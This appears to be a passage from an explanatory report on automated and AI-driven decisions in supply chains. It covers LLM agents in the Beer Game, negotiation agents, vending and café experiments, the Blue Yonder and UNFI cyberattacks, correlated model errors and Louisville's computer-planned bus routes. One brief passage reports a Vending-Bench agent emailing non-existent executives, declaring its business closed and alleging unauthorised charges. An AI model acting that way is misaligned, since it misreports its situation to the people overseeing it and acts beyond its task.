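Smoothing does much less to reduce the variation caused by the agents' own inconsistency, because every firm adds more of it. If inconsistency gives each agent's target a variance of 1, the retailer's orders have a variance of 2, because ordering a case too many one week means ordering one too few the next. With the same smoothed forecasts, the factory's orders have a variance of at least 2 × (1 + 1.44 + 1.44² + 1.44³), or about 15. So orders at the top of the chain could be unsteady even if customers are very steady. The model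 assumes that orders can be negative and that each agent's errors are independent of the others'. The second assumption is doubtful when all four agents run the same program.

### Why voting did not help

A common way to make a language model's answers more consistent is to ask the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. The researchers tried this with 10 answers per order and then with 100, but the runs still differed substantially and the extreme orders remained. Taking the median instead made little difference.

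Voting over a model's repeated answers works when the model is usually right. In their view, these models lacked a stable way of deciding how much to order. They overreacted to backlogs and neglected beer already on its way, much as human players do. A hundred answers from the same model can repeat the same bad reasoning.

A vote can also come out differently from one run to the next. Suppose 40 percent of a model's answers to a situation are 8 cases, 38 percent are 20 cases, and the rest are scattered. A vote over 100 answers will pick 20 cases about two times in five. The difference of 12 cases passes up the chain like any other error. The vote also uses a hundred times as much computing as a single answer.

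### Spending caps and shared data

Limiting what the agents could spend worked better. A guardrail capped spending at twice total customer demand, which is 368 cases in a 25-week game where customers want 184. In 20-week games, the cap cut average costs by 25 percent for GPT-5 mini, 39 percent for GPT-4o mini and 41 percent for Llama 4 Maverick, but by only 3 percent for Qwen-3 4B, which already ordered sensibly most of the time. The cap helped Qwen-3 4B more over 25 weeks, when runs had more time to go wrong. Its average cost fell 22 percent, its worst run cost 45 percent less, and its variation fell from 26 to 12 percent.

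The cap is easy to add and needs no access to the model's internals, so a firm can apply it to a commercial product. Choosing its level is harder, because a real buyer doesn't know in advance how much customers will want, as the researchers did with beer. In the earlier example of a shop after a week of panic buying, a cap at twice the usual order would have cut the mistaken order from 420 cartons to 280. In March 2020, when demand for some goods was six to eight times normal, the same cap would have blocked orders that shops needed.

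Giving the agents more information had mixed effects. The researchers added a coordinating agent that could see the whole chain and pass on selected facts, but placed no orders itself. When it gave every firm that week's customer purchases, costs fell for all the models, by between 7 percent for Qwen and 38 percent for GPT-4o mini. When it also supplied five weeks of history and an analysis of how much demand varied, GPT-4o mini's costs fell by 69 percent, but the more advanced models did worse than with the single weekly figure. Reports of other firms' stock often made orders swing more.

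That last result contrasts with Croson and Donohue's finding that sharing stock information steadies human players' orders. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, tested 11 language models as stand-ins for people in nine such management experiments, and only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini reproduced the steadying effect. Agents near the factory could destabilise the chain even when those near the customer used the shared data properly. The models did much better at tasks with a single decision-maker, but their answers often had a different spread from people's. A company that tests an ordering policy on simulated managers may therefore misjudge how often real managers will make extreme decisions. The study left out models designed for step-by-step reasoning, which might do better.

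Small changes in wording also affected costs. Telling the agents to minimise "the weighted average of backlog and holding costs", rather than total costs, cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 44 percent. In the detailed results, the same change raised costs by 22 percent for GPT-5 mini and 70 percent for the small Qwen model, and lowered them by 15 percent for Llama 4 Maverick, although the researchers call the effect on advanced models negligible. A firm that changes its model would therefore have to test its instructions again.

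### Training the agents for the job

Extra training helped more than any cap or report. The researchers trained Qwen-3 4B with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and a program adjusts it to make the more successful actions more likely. Their method, group relative policy optimisation, judges each action against other attempts at the same task.

The model plays a batch of complete games with randomly generated demand. For every order, the program adds up the firm's costs from that week to the end of the game, because a bad order may not raise costs until the beer arrives three weeks later. It then compares this total with the totals for the same firm in the same week of the other games. If the wholesaler's order in week 6 led to later costs of $300 in one game, $400 in another and $500 in a third, the average is $400. The program makes the model more likely to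 place orders like the one in the $300 game and less likely to place orders like the one in the $500 game. All four firms use copies of one model, so it is trained on orders from every position in the chain, though during play each copy receives only its own firm's figures.

After training, the average cost over 25 weeks fell by 40 percent, from $1,585 to $952, and the most expensive of 30 runs cost less than the average run before training. The variation halved to 13 percent. Even without a cap on orders, no firm ordered as many as 100 cases in any week, and adding a cap brought only a small further gain. This is good evidence that language models are not too random for such work. Most of the instability came from using general-purpose models that nobody had trained to manage stock.

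But the improvement depended on training the four firms' agents together. When the researchers gave each firm a separate model and trained it only on that firm's costs, the agents had higher costs than untrained ones, and extreme orders still appeared late in the game. Independent companies are in roughly this position, since a brewery and a supermarket rarely show each other their accounts. A retailer that owns its warehouses could train the agents for several stages together.

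The researchers conclude that the stronger method depends on having cost data from the whole chain, but that may be only part of why it did better. The most successful version of the joint training scored each agent on its own later costs, and the separately trained agents lacked a common model that had learned from all four positions. If the common model is what matters, companies might get some of the benefit by training one together in simulation, without disclosing their cost data.

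It is harder to know what these results would mean in a real warehouse. The game has one product, fixed delays and a single change in demand. The trained model had practised on random demand and still coped with the standard step from 4 to 8 in the test, but the rules of the game stayed the same. The experiments do not show what it would do if a supplier stopped shipping. The models were small or already dated by May 2026, and students learning the game are a weak stand-in for professional buyers, who have forecasting software and can phone their suppliers.

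### Agents that negotiate

Real buyers also have to agree on a price. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, report that Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. To see how well such agents bargain without human approval or other safeguards, Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between language models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each one, a buyer and a seller bargained over a quantity and a total payment, and only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low.

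The agents reached a deal in 98.9 percent of negotiations, and the deals captured 95.4 percent of the profit available to the two sides together. They took about three rounds on average, compared with the 1.25 that game theory predicts for fully rational players. Whether the extra rounds matter depends on how much harm a delay would do. A round takes seconds, but a human approval step between rounds could take days.

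In 19.2 percent of negotiations, the weakest models accepted a contract that left one side with a loss, despite instructions to refuse such offers. The rate was 0.6 percent for mid-range models and zero for the strongest. In the experiment each unit cost the seller 30 to make, so a seller that accepted 1,100 for 40 units would lose 100. A few lines of code can check the profit on each contract before anyone signs it, and Liang and Xu regard that check as necessary for the weaker models.

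Checking that a deal is profitable won't show whether a firm is getting a poor share of the profit. When the same model played both sides, the buyer's share averaged 40 percent with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's. Instructions about how patient each agent should be affected the split even more. A company that gives all its buyers the same AI supplier's agent could therefore concede a little too much in thousands of contracts without any single contract looking wrong.

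### Newer models and a real café

The students are the only outside benchmark in the Beer Game cost figures. A company thinking of delegating its orders would learn more from a comparison with the stock-control software it already has. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison with much newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. One agent ran 20 simulated vending machines for 180 days, choosing from 1,372 products. Orders took three days to reach a shared warehouse, every visit to restock a machine cost money, and food went out of date. The simulated customers were modelled on sales records from a real vending company, but the assumptions about how they respond to prices are untested.

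Four of the five models ended with less than a conventional rule-based program did. They had trouble working out which actions were possible, managing the stock they had committed to, and turning experience into better rules. Shi and colleagues set every model to its highest level of reasoning, so a lack of thinking time probably doesn't explain the results. Because the test involves a single business, it can't show whether newer models still produce an agent bullwhip, but it suggests that the simple formulas remain hard to beat at routine ordering.

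Newer models seem less likely to break down completely. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), an earlier simulation with one vending machine, an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to stock the machine, emailed non-existent executives about an "URGENT" failure and declared the business closed. When the simulation kept deducting fees, the agent wrote to complain of unauthorised charges.

Andon Labs, a start-up that puts AI agents in charge of small businesses, has since moved on to real shops and cafés. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that he doubted humans could do much better. A lead agent there directs others that handle purchasing, logistics and customers.

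Ordering mistakes at Andon Labs' café in Stockholm give reason for caution. An agent called Mona manages the café, and human baristas make the coffee. Mona runs on Google's Gemini, according to Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop*. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reports that the agent ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for the tiny café. On some days it bought far too much bread, and on others it missed the bakeries' deadlines, so the staff had to take sandwiches off the menu. It bought 120 eggs even though the café had no stove, according to an Andon Labs account quoted by Willison (2026). It also placed ten separate orders with one supplier in 48 hours, wasting $106 on delivery, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*.

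This was a single café that Andon Labs set up as an experiment, so it proves little. Petersson told Daily Sabah that the likely cause was the agent's limited context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Once earlier orders drop out of that window, the agent has no record of them. Players of the Beer Game make a similar mistake when they overlook beer that is already on its way. Ordinary stock software avoids this by keeping a list of open orders and subtracting them before it places a new one. An agent could consult the same list.

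## One software supplier behind many retailers: the Blue Yonder attack of 2024

On 21 November 2024, a ransomware attack disrupted systems that Blue Yonder, a supply chain software company based in Arizona, was running for its customers. In such an attack, criminals typically lock a company's files and demand money to release them. Blue Yonder, which belongs to Panasonic, has more than 3,000 customers, according to ITPro's *Blue Yonder ransomware attack disrupts grocery, retail, and hospitality firms*. They include Starbucks, Nestlé and four of Britain's largest supermarket chains. Its software uses machine learning to forecast demand and adjust stock, but most of the failures customers reported were in more ordinary tools for running warehouses and scheduling staff.

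### What failed, and what people did by hand

The attack hit Blue Yonder's "managed services hosted environment", the computers on which it runs software for customers (*Customer Update*, 2024). The next day the company said it saw no suspicious activity in its separate systems on Azure, Microsoft's public cloud. ABC News' *Ransomware attack on software supplier disrupts operations for Starbucks and other retailers* reports that Gap and Walgreens said the attack had not affected them. The separation between the two sets of systems may explain why.

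Starbucks lost the system that managed baristas' schedules and recorded their hours. The outage affected around 11,000 stores in North America, according to ASIS International's *Starbucks, Grocers Revert to Manual Processes After Ransomware Attack*. Managers worked out pay by hand from the shifts they had scheduled. Jackson (2024) pointed out in *Starbucks, Supermarkets Targeted in Ransomware Attack* that this left room for error, because people do not always work exactly the hours they are scheduled for. By the following Tuesday Starbucks could process payroll again, and it said the outage had not affected how it served customers.

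Morrisons, a British supermarket chain, had a harder time. It had to shut down the warehouse system for its fresh food and produce, and for four days it couldn't see how much stock it had. Its chief executive, Rami Baitieh, told LBC (2025) that the company quickly found a workaround but availability in its shops still "fell significantly". It had not fully recovered by 29 January, ten weeks after the attack. Davey's *UK's Morrisons says cyber attack at technology provider dented Christmas sales* reports that Christmas sales also suffered, and that growth in the quarter to the end of January was below the previous quarter's 4.9 percent. Baitieh later told The Independent that Morrisons had "bounced back strongly" by the quarter to 27 April.

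Sainsbury's, one of its main rivals, also switched to contingency plans, but had its service back within five days. Blue Yonder took longer to recover. It said on 1 December that several customers were back online, and on 12 December, three weeks after the attack, that it had restored a "significant majority" of customers.

The type of work probably explains much of the difference between Starbucks and Morrisons. Starbucks could divide the fallback work among thousands of managers, each of whom needed to know only who had worked in one café. Tracking perishable food in a warehouse, where the stock changes all day and lorries are waiting to load, is much harder to divide up.

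### One distributor, thousands of shops

In June 2025 a cyberattack on the food distributor United Natural Foods (UNFI) emptied shelves even in shops whose own software was working. UNFI is the main supplier to Whole Foods, an American grocery chain. UNFI serves more than 30,000 locations from 55 distribution centres and warehouses, according to The Record's *United Natural Foods says week-long cyber incident will impact quarterly income* (2025).

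UNFI noticed unusual activity on its network on 5 June and had shut down the whole network by the evening of 6 June. Claims Journal (2025) reported that this stopped everything from ordering to shipping across the country. A forklift operator said that UNFI sent warehouse staff home that Friday, after managers could not phone to tell them not to come in. Some returned on Sunday and prepared shipments with pen and paper. National Co+op Grocers, which represents food co-operatives, asked UNFI to keep sending at least the top-selling products, and told its members this was "the best and only option" for getting goods from the company.

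Most systems were partly working again after about ten days. In July, UNFI estimated that it had lost $350 million to $400 million in sales, according to Distribution Strategy Group's *UNFI Restores Operations After Cyberattack, Cuts Profit Outlook for Fiscal 2025* (2025). The company's sales for that quarter were $7.7 billion, or about $85 million a day, so it lost a little over four days of sales. Manual shipping and catch-up orders presumably prevented further losses. UNFI also estimated pre-tax costs of $65 million to $75 million, including $20 million for extra labour, spoiled goods and the inefficiency of working by hand. Distribution Strategy Group's *UNFI Returns to Profit as Restructuring Efforts Lift Margins, Reduce Debt* (2026) reports $20 million in insurance recoveries.

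In both incidents, working software stopped because intruders broke in, not because an AI model made an error. UNFI shut down its own systems, much as a driverless car makes a safe stop. The shutdown limited what the intruders could do, but it also halted deliveries.

The incidents show how a correlated failure can spread through a supplier. Morrisons and Sainsbury's are competitors, yet both lost a service on the same day because they had bought it from the same company. A second software supplier or a well-rehearsed manual method would have helped. Using different AI models protects retailers from an outage in the same way, provided the models do not run on the same computers. It is less clear whether this also keeps retailers from making the same bad decisions.

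### When a better algorithm makes everyone worse off

Algorithmic monoculture takes its name from farming, where a single disease can destroy a region's harvest if every field grows the same variety. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that sharing a good algorithm can do harm even when nothing unusual happens, although the farming analogy suggests that harm comes only from unusual events.

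In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator, but it gives both firms the same ranking, whereas the evaluators make their mistakes independently. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest candidate on its list who is still available.

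Suppose the average quality of the person a firm hires works out as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 71 | 69 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 77 | 70 |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does. It gets 77 instead of 71 if the rival doesn't use the algorithm, and 70 instead of 69 if the rival does. So both firms adopt it and end up with 70 each, when they would have had 71 each if neither had adopted it. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make everyone's journey slower.

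The firm that hires second loses out. If both firms use the same list, the second firm gets the candidate ranked second, whereas with its own list it would get its first choice unless the other firm had already hired that person. Under the conditions of the proof, when two independent lists disagree about who is best, the candidate ranked first on either list is better on average than the one ranked second on that list. An accurate rival is also more likely to hire the strongest candidate, which leaves weaker candidates for the second firm.

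The effect appears when the algorithm is only somewhat better than the people it replaces. If it is nearly perfect, the two firms will hire the two best candidates. The losses in the paper's examples are small: about 4 percent in one case with two firms and 0.2 percent in another with three. One standard model of ranking produces no loss. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) extends the analysis to any number of firms and sources of advice, and finds that firms acting in their own interest always achieve at least half the best possible total. The paper describes this result as reassuring, although losing half would be serious in a food supply.

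*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) objects that a single algorithm could match or beat separate ones by combining all the information they would have used. It also argues that firms will look for independent information if doing so is profitable. They may do so once they can see what they lose by sharing an algorithm, but Kleinberg and Raghavan warn that a small, steady loss is hard to notice.

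The argument applies best when firms compete for something limited. Two supermarkets don't take milk sales from each other by using the same forecast, but two shippers that want the same lorry are in much the same position as the hiring firms. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulated a freight market in which language models chose the carriers. The models' choices converged to an extreme degree on the first day. How long this lasted depended on the market's institutions, where prices, capacity and ratings responded to those choices, not on which models took part.

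### How often different models make the same mistake

Suppose two retailers use different AI buyers, each of which is wrong 10 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent, of decisions. If their errors coincide fully, both are wrong on 10 percent. Anything in between depends on the correlation of their errors, r:

chance that both are wrong = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

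Here p is each buyer's error rate, and r runs from 0 for independent errors to 1 for errors that always coincide. If p is 0.1, the two buyers are wrong together on 10 of 1,000 decisions when r is 0, 55 when r is 0.5 and 100 when r is 1.

The largest study of such overlap is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025). They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Stanford University's Helm leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. Counting only shared errors keeps two good models from looking alike merely because both are usually right.

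On Helm, when both models in a pair were wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which offered ten options, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

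Changing supplier made only a modest difference. Agreement between two models was about 2 percentage points higher on Helm if they came from the same company, and 7 points higher on Hugging Face, where sharing a basic design added another 8. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. If that holds for buying decisions, retailers that each choose the best available model will tend to make similar mistakes.

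Kim and colleagues also tested 20 models on 1,800 pairings of a CV with a job description, and used the scores to simulate hiring. When 20 firms each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants, around 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms' decisions had been independent, the figure would have been 0.75^20, or 0.3 percent. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable. In a second simulation, firms hired the best people when each used a recent model from a different company. Those models shared more errors than models chosen at random, but their greater accuracy made up for it.

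The 60 percent figure can't be used as r in the formula because it measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. It may also exaggerate how alike the models are, since some wrong answers are tempting to almost anyone. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that raw agreement has to be judged against how tempting each wrong answer is.

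*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges that pick the better of two answers, and it measured a correlation that does fit the formula. On one benchmark, the errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. With an r of 0.42, the two AI buyers would both be wrong on 4.8 percent of decisions, nearly five times the rate if their errors were independent. Giving both buyers a Gemini model would not have raised that rate. Pairing a leading model with one that anyone can download lowered the correlation to 0.07, but the downloadable models were less accurate.

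Ordering stock means estimating quantities, which two other studies come closer to testing. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough numerical estimates and found an average correlation of 0.59 between different models' errors. For n models, the equivalent number of independent ones is

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

so 30 models were worth 30 ÷ (1 + 29 × 0.59), or about 1.65. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) put the correlation at 0.77 for GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, against a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. The human range comes from earlier research, though, and on a set of questions with more surprises any group of forecasters would look more alike.

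Models can also be confident in the errors they share. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three newer Claude models on 46 hard questions, and all four got the same six questions wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, each tended to repeat it when asked again. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a second model from another company will miss some of the mistakes a firm most needs it to catch.

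None of these tests used real orders. A conventional forecasting program learns from one retailer's own sales, so two retailers' programs may have less in common than two language models trained on mostly the same text. Forecasting programs can still fail together when customers everywhere change their habits, as in March 2020.

### Is a large supplier the safer choice?

A retailer could reasonably still prefer a large supplier after the Blue Yonder attack. A company with 3,000 customers can pay for security staff around the clock and fix a weakness once for all of them. A small chain with its own server may have only one technician, and its system failures seldom make the news. A large supplier is also probably less likely to close down and leave its customers without support, as one tractor maker did. Blue Yonder's statement about Azure fits this view, since the attack apparently did not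 affect the part of its business on that very large cloud. But that is a single case, and intruders got into UNFI's network even though UNFI was also a large company.

Both sides can be right, because one is concerned with how often outages happen and the other with how many firms they hit at once. If 100 retailers each run their own system with a 2 percent chance of a serious outage in any year, an average of two will have an outage each year, and their customers can shop elsewhere. If all 100 move to a shared supplier with a 0.5 percent chance, the average falls to half a retailer outage per year, but all 100 retailers stop together, on average once every 200 years. The shared supplier does less harm overall unless a joint outage does more than four times as much harm per retailer as a separate one. That might well be the case for food, because customers could find other nearby shops empty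 too.

To settle the question, researchers would need outage rates per customer per year for suppliers of different sizes and for retailers that run their own systems, all counted the same way. They would also need to know how long each outage lasted, how many customers lost service at once, and what share of a town's food sales those customers accounted for. Suppliers hold much of this data and have little reason to publish it. Blue Yonder declined to say how many of its customers the attack had affected.

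## Computer-made school bus routes in Louisville, 2023

On 9 August 2023, the public school district in Louisville, Kentucky, began the school year with bus routes that a computer program had designed. Some children got home near 10 p.m. The whole fleet ran on one timetable with very little slack, so buses all over the county fell behind together. There was no outage, and no intruder like those later at Blue Yonder and UNFI.

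### What a routing program optimises

A school bus usually makes several trips each morning, dropping one group of pupils at school before collecting the next. Each trip is called a run, and a bus's runs together make up its route. A district with 1,500 runs needs 1,500 buses if all its schools start at the same time, but only 500 if it staggers the start times so that each bus can make three runs.

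For a school district, the cheapest plan is usually the one with the fewest buses and drivers, so the routing program searches for that plan. People set limits such as how long a pupil may ride, how far a pupil may walk to a stop, how early the first stop may be, how many pupils fit on a bus and how long before the bell it must arrive. The program also needs estimates of how long each stop takes. Some programs choose the school start times as well, which gives them more ways to reduce the number of buses.

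A plan scores better for using fewer buses, but not for doing better than a limit requires. If buses must arrive at least 5 minutes before the bell, a plan with arrivals 20 minutes before the bell scores no higher than one with arrivals 5 minutes before. If the 5-minute plan saves one bus, the program will pick it. Spare time therefore tends to disappear unless someone writes it into the limits.

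Adding spare time to each run is also expensive because it can require more buses. Suppose a bus has three hours for its morning work and each run takes 55 minutes, including the drive to the next one. The bus can make three runs in 165 minutes. If 10 spare minutes are added to each run, three runs take 195 minutes, so the bus can make only two. The 1,500 runs would then need 750 buses instead of 500, although a planner could probably shorten some runs and avoid part of that increase.

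### Why Jefferson County bought the plan

Jefferson County Public Schools ran 770 bus routes in 2021–22 and did not have enough drivers. The school board had also approved a new school choice plan that let pupils in west Louisville attend a school near home. Pupils already enrolled could stay where they were, so the buses had to serve the old and new boundaries at once. Staff estimated that this would take 100 more routes, and the routing company AlphaRoute estimated 125. Staff expected to start 2023–24 with only about 550 drivers. Much of what is known about the district's decisions comes from a 2024 audit that the board commissioned, Prismatic Services' *An Assessment of the Transportation Program and the Transportation Activities*.

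AlphaRoute offered to plan the routes and the start times together. The district hired it without competitive bidding and paid it a total of $858,167. A district spokesperson told WHAS11 that AlphaRoute was the only company the district could find that also had a tool for optimising start times (*Auditing company blames JCPS and AlphaRoute for August bus fiasco*). Prismatic found no sign that staff had researched the market thoroughly or checked AlphaRoute's references.

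The finished plan used 567 buses. It replaced two main start times with three, at 7:40, 8:40 and 9:40, plus six others that served a few schools each. Drivers were used to making two runs each morning and two each afternoon. By January 2024, most buses made three runs in the morning, and 57 percent made four or five in the afternoon.

### The first day

On the first day, buses failed to pick up some pupils in the morning and brought others home near 10 p.m. (Loller, O'Brien and Schreiner, 2023, *The tech company touting its MIT connection that stranded Kentucky school kids*). The district cancelled classes for more than a week and began reopening schools in stages on 18 August.

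GPS records show that lateness grew through the morning. Of the recorded arrivals, 45 percent came after the bell at schools starting at 7:40, 74 percent at those starting at 8:40 and 83 percent at those starting at 9:40. In the afternoon, 16 percent of buses reached schools more than 45 minutes after dismissal. Some of the late readings may be false, because the district had not set up the GPS boundaries around its schools properly. But one would expect lateness to grow this way if buses that finished one run late started the next one late.

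Delays from earlier runs can't have caused most of the lateness at 7:40, because few buses had been to another school by then. Unfamiliar routes probably contributed. Drivers were used to about 12 pages of directions and now had more than 30, which didn't include the way from the bus compound to the first stop. They got no more than the usual time to practise.

### The changed planning figures

Before planning the routes, AlphaRoute sent the district a list of questions about its limits and stop times. Prismatic Services compared the district's answers with the figures AlphaRoute later noted beside them. The question marks are in the district's own answers.

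| Planning figure | District's answer | AlphaRoute's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival before the opening bell | "15-20?" minutes | 5 minutes |
| Boarding or leaving, per pupil | "10?" seconds | 5 seconds |
| Time per stop, however many pupils | "60?" seconds | 30 seconds |
| Wait at a school before the next run | Probably 5–10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Longest ride | Formerly 60 minutes, since extended | 70 minutes, or 90 for magnet schools |
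| Pupils on a high school bus | 66, ideally fewer | 55 |

Magnet schools are specialised and draw pupils from across the district, so their pupils often travel further. The ride limit is a smaller change than it appears, because the district had already relaxed its 60-minute target when drivers became scarce. The lower number of pupils per bus made it harder to reduce the number of buses. The other changes made this easier, but Prismatic judged that they probably also made the routes harder to complete on time.

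### How five seconds become fifteen minutes

If the schedule allows 5 seconds too few for each pupil, a run with 60 pupils ends 5 minutes late. A bus that makes three such runs with no spare time between them is 10 minutes late after the second and 15 minutes late after the third, even without traffic or added stops. If each stop also takes 30 seconds longer than planned, a run with 10 stops takes another 5 minutes, and the third run ends 30 minutes late.

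The number of pupils who miss the start of school depends on how long before the bell their buses are scheduled to arrive. If a bus is scheduled to reach each of three schools 5 minutes before the bell but loses 5 minutes on every run, it reaches the first school at the bell, the second 5 minutes after the bell and the third 10 minutes after. With a 15-minute margin, it would have reached all three in time.

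That margin doesn't help the bus to catch up, though. For that, it needs spare time between runs:

delay after this run = (delay after the last run − spare time, or 0 if that is negative) + delay added on this run

If a bus loses 5 minutes on every run and has 5 minutes to spare between runs, it is never more than 5 minutes late. With 2 minutes to spare, it finishes its first three runs 5, 8 and 11 minutes late. With no spare time, the runs are tightly coupled, and it finishes them 5, 10 and 15 minutes late.

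A timetable without spare time produces delays even if its estimates are right on average. Suppose each run is equally likely to take 5 minutes more or 5 minutes less than planned. A bus that is ahead of schedule has to wait, because pupils come to the stop at the published time, so it can't use the time it gained to offset later delays. After three runs, a bus will be 5 minutes late on average, and one time in eight it will be 15 minutes late.

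The 60 pupils in the first calculation are a full load, but many buses carried fewer. The district planned for all of the roughly 63,000 pupils entitled to ride, while about 50,000 rode the previous year, according to state figures. If only 48 of the 60 ride and each takes 10 seconds to board, boarding takes 480 seconds instead of the planned 300, and the run ends 3 minutes late rather than 5. The audit cites no measurement for either boarding time, though staff could have timed boarding on a few dozen buses.

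### The 5,000 added stops

AlphaRoute blamed much of the trouble on stops that district staff added after it delivered the plan, about 2,500 in the morning and 2,500 in the afternoon. The company said staff had not updated the travel times on some routes or adjusted the buses' later runs. Superintendent Marty Pollio agreed that the district had not properly allowed for the extra time. Loller and colleagues reported him saying that the new timetable, unlike the old one, left no room for mistakes.

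The additions raised the number of stops by 15 percent, from 33,363 to 38,389. If about half of the new stops, or 2,500, were spread evenly over roughly 1,500 morning runs, each run would gain 1.7 stops. At two minutes per stop, including the detour, each run would last more than 3 minutes longer, and a bus with three runs would finish 10 minutes late. In practice, some buses would have gained several stops and others none.

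Prismatic concluded that staff added many of these stops to repair the plan. It estimated that staff needed about 3,000 stops for pupils who had kept their old schools and had no stop, 1,250 for pupils who had a stop in only one direction, 298 for places such as daycare centres and 200 for two schools that the plan had mostly left out. Including two smaller categories, its estimates total 5,018, almost exactly the number added. But Prismatic wrote that neither the company nor the district could say how many stops staff had added for each reason.

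AlphaRoute's chief executive, John Hanlon, told LPM News, the newsroom of Louisville's public radio stations, that the finding about the two schools was "100% untrue". He said fewer than 100 pupils had lacked a morning or afternoon stop. Pollio gave another explanation, saying that new pupils had enrolled and parents had asked for different stops.

The dates may reconcile some of this. The district emailed AlphaRoute its pupil data on 13 June, then approved 3,469 school choice applications in July and 3,212 more in August. AlphaRoute could therefore have planned a stop for every pupil in the June data and still left thousands without one. Comparing that data with the list of added stops would show how many pupils the company missed and how many were missing from the data the district sent.

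### What the company and the district said

AlphaRoute told WHAS11 that the planning figures were changed at the district's direction, and that most of the problems attributed to the company came from "direct guidance or approvals" by district staff or from timelines the district imposed. Prismatic's comparison shows that the figures changed but not who decided to change them, which a signed record of each change would have shown.

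The two sides also disagree about why the routes were late. Prismatic says the district expected them in March and May but received incomplete routes on 10 July and final ones on 17 July. Hanlon says that the company delivered its intended final plan in May and that the district then asked for another based on new data. Prismatic replied that the May files were incomplete and meant only for checking stop locations, according to LPM News' *JCPS busing contractor disputes audit findings in report sent to school board*. An AlphaRoute representative had also told the auditors that even the July routes were only meant to be about 80 percent complete.

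Hanlon accused Prismatic of a conflict of interest because it advises school districts on routes and start times. Prismatic said that it did not sell algorithms or routing software and had disclosed its advisory work when it bid for the audit. Hanlon's objection is a reason to be cautious about Prismatic's opinions on AlphaRoute's design, but it matters less for the GPS records or the district's written answers.

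District leaders accepted 16 of the auditor's 17 recommendations, according to LPM News' *Pollio, top JCPS staff send board a formal response to transportation audit*. They said they already followed the other, which was to name a manager for each outside contract. They mainly disputed lead auditor Tatia Prieto's claim to the school board that the district could improve the routes without cutting services and was short of only 17 drivers. The district's operations chief called the driver figure "patently false". If Prieto was right, the district could have put some spare time back into the timetable by hiring a few more drivers.

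### Algorithm, inputs or launch?

Bad inputs explain part of the failure. If someone enters 5 seconds as the boarding time per pupil, the program will build the timetable around that figure. The district's stated aim also included less crowded buses and shorter rides, but AlphaRoute's note beside that aim began with reducing the number of buses and mentioned neither. Aaron Schecter, a University of Georgia researcher who had not examined AlphaRoute's software, told Loller and colleagues that such a program can meet its goal on average without accounting for the worst cases.

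The plan also had problems that better boarding times would not have fixed. In about a quarter of cases, a morning bus served two or more schools with the same start time. In the afternoon, a bus can't be at two schools when both let out, so the plan made pupils at the second school wait. Some stops required children to cross large roads without a crossing. Prismatic estimated that at least 80 percent of routes differed between morning and afternoon. The district had allowed this, and AlphaRoute believed it would save 10 percent of the buses. Fleet mileage in December 2023 was 45 percent higher than a year earlier. Longer drives expose buses to more traffic, but the increase doesn't prove the program failed, since its main task was to save buses.

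As an alternative, Prismatic suggested that 500 buses and three start times might be enough, because 500 buses with 60 pupils each could carry all 30,000 elementary pupils. This is not fully convincing, because it assumes that nearly every bus could fill up with children who live near one another and attend the same school. There is better evidence from a Maryland district that carries a similar number of pupils with 519 buses and three start times, although Prismatic had worked for that district.

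The district's handling of the launch turned a poor plan into an emergency. The district had meant to start with a small number of schools in August 2022, but then decided to change school choice, start times and routes together in August 2023. It kept its transportation department out of most of the planning and turned down the department's director when he asked to take part. While AlphaRoute was designing the routes, its updates gave the number of buses but not how long each route would take. Transportation staff found many faults when they saw the routes in mid-July and worked 35 days in a row trying to fix them.

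Several days before school opened, district leaders had a list of more than 70 schools where they expected buses to be 20 to 30 minutes late. Staff at one school pointed out that some buses would arrive more than an hour after dismissal, and the central office in effect told them to wait and see. People had formal authority over the plan throughout, so they were approving the computer's routes rather than delegating control to it. But they could not check about 1,500 morning runs in three weeks, and they had no fallback because the old routes no longer matched the start times or the pupils' schools.

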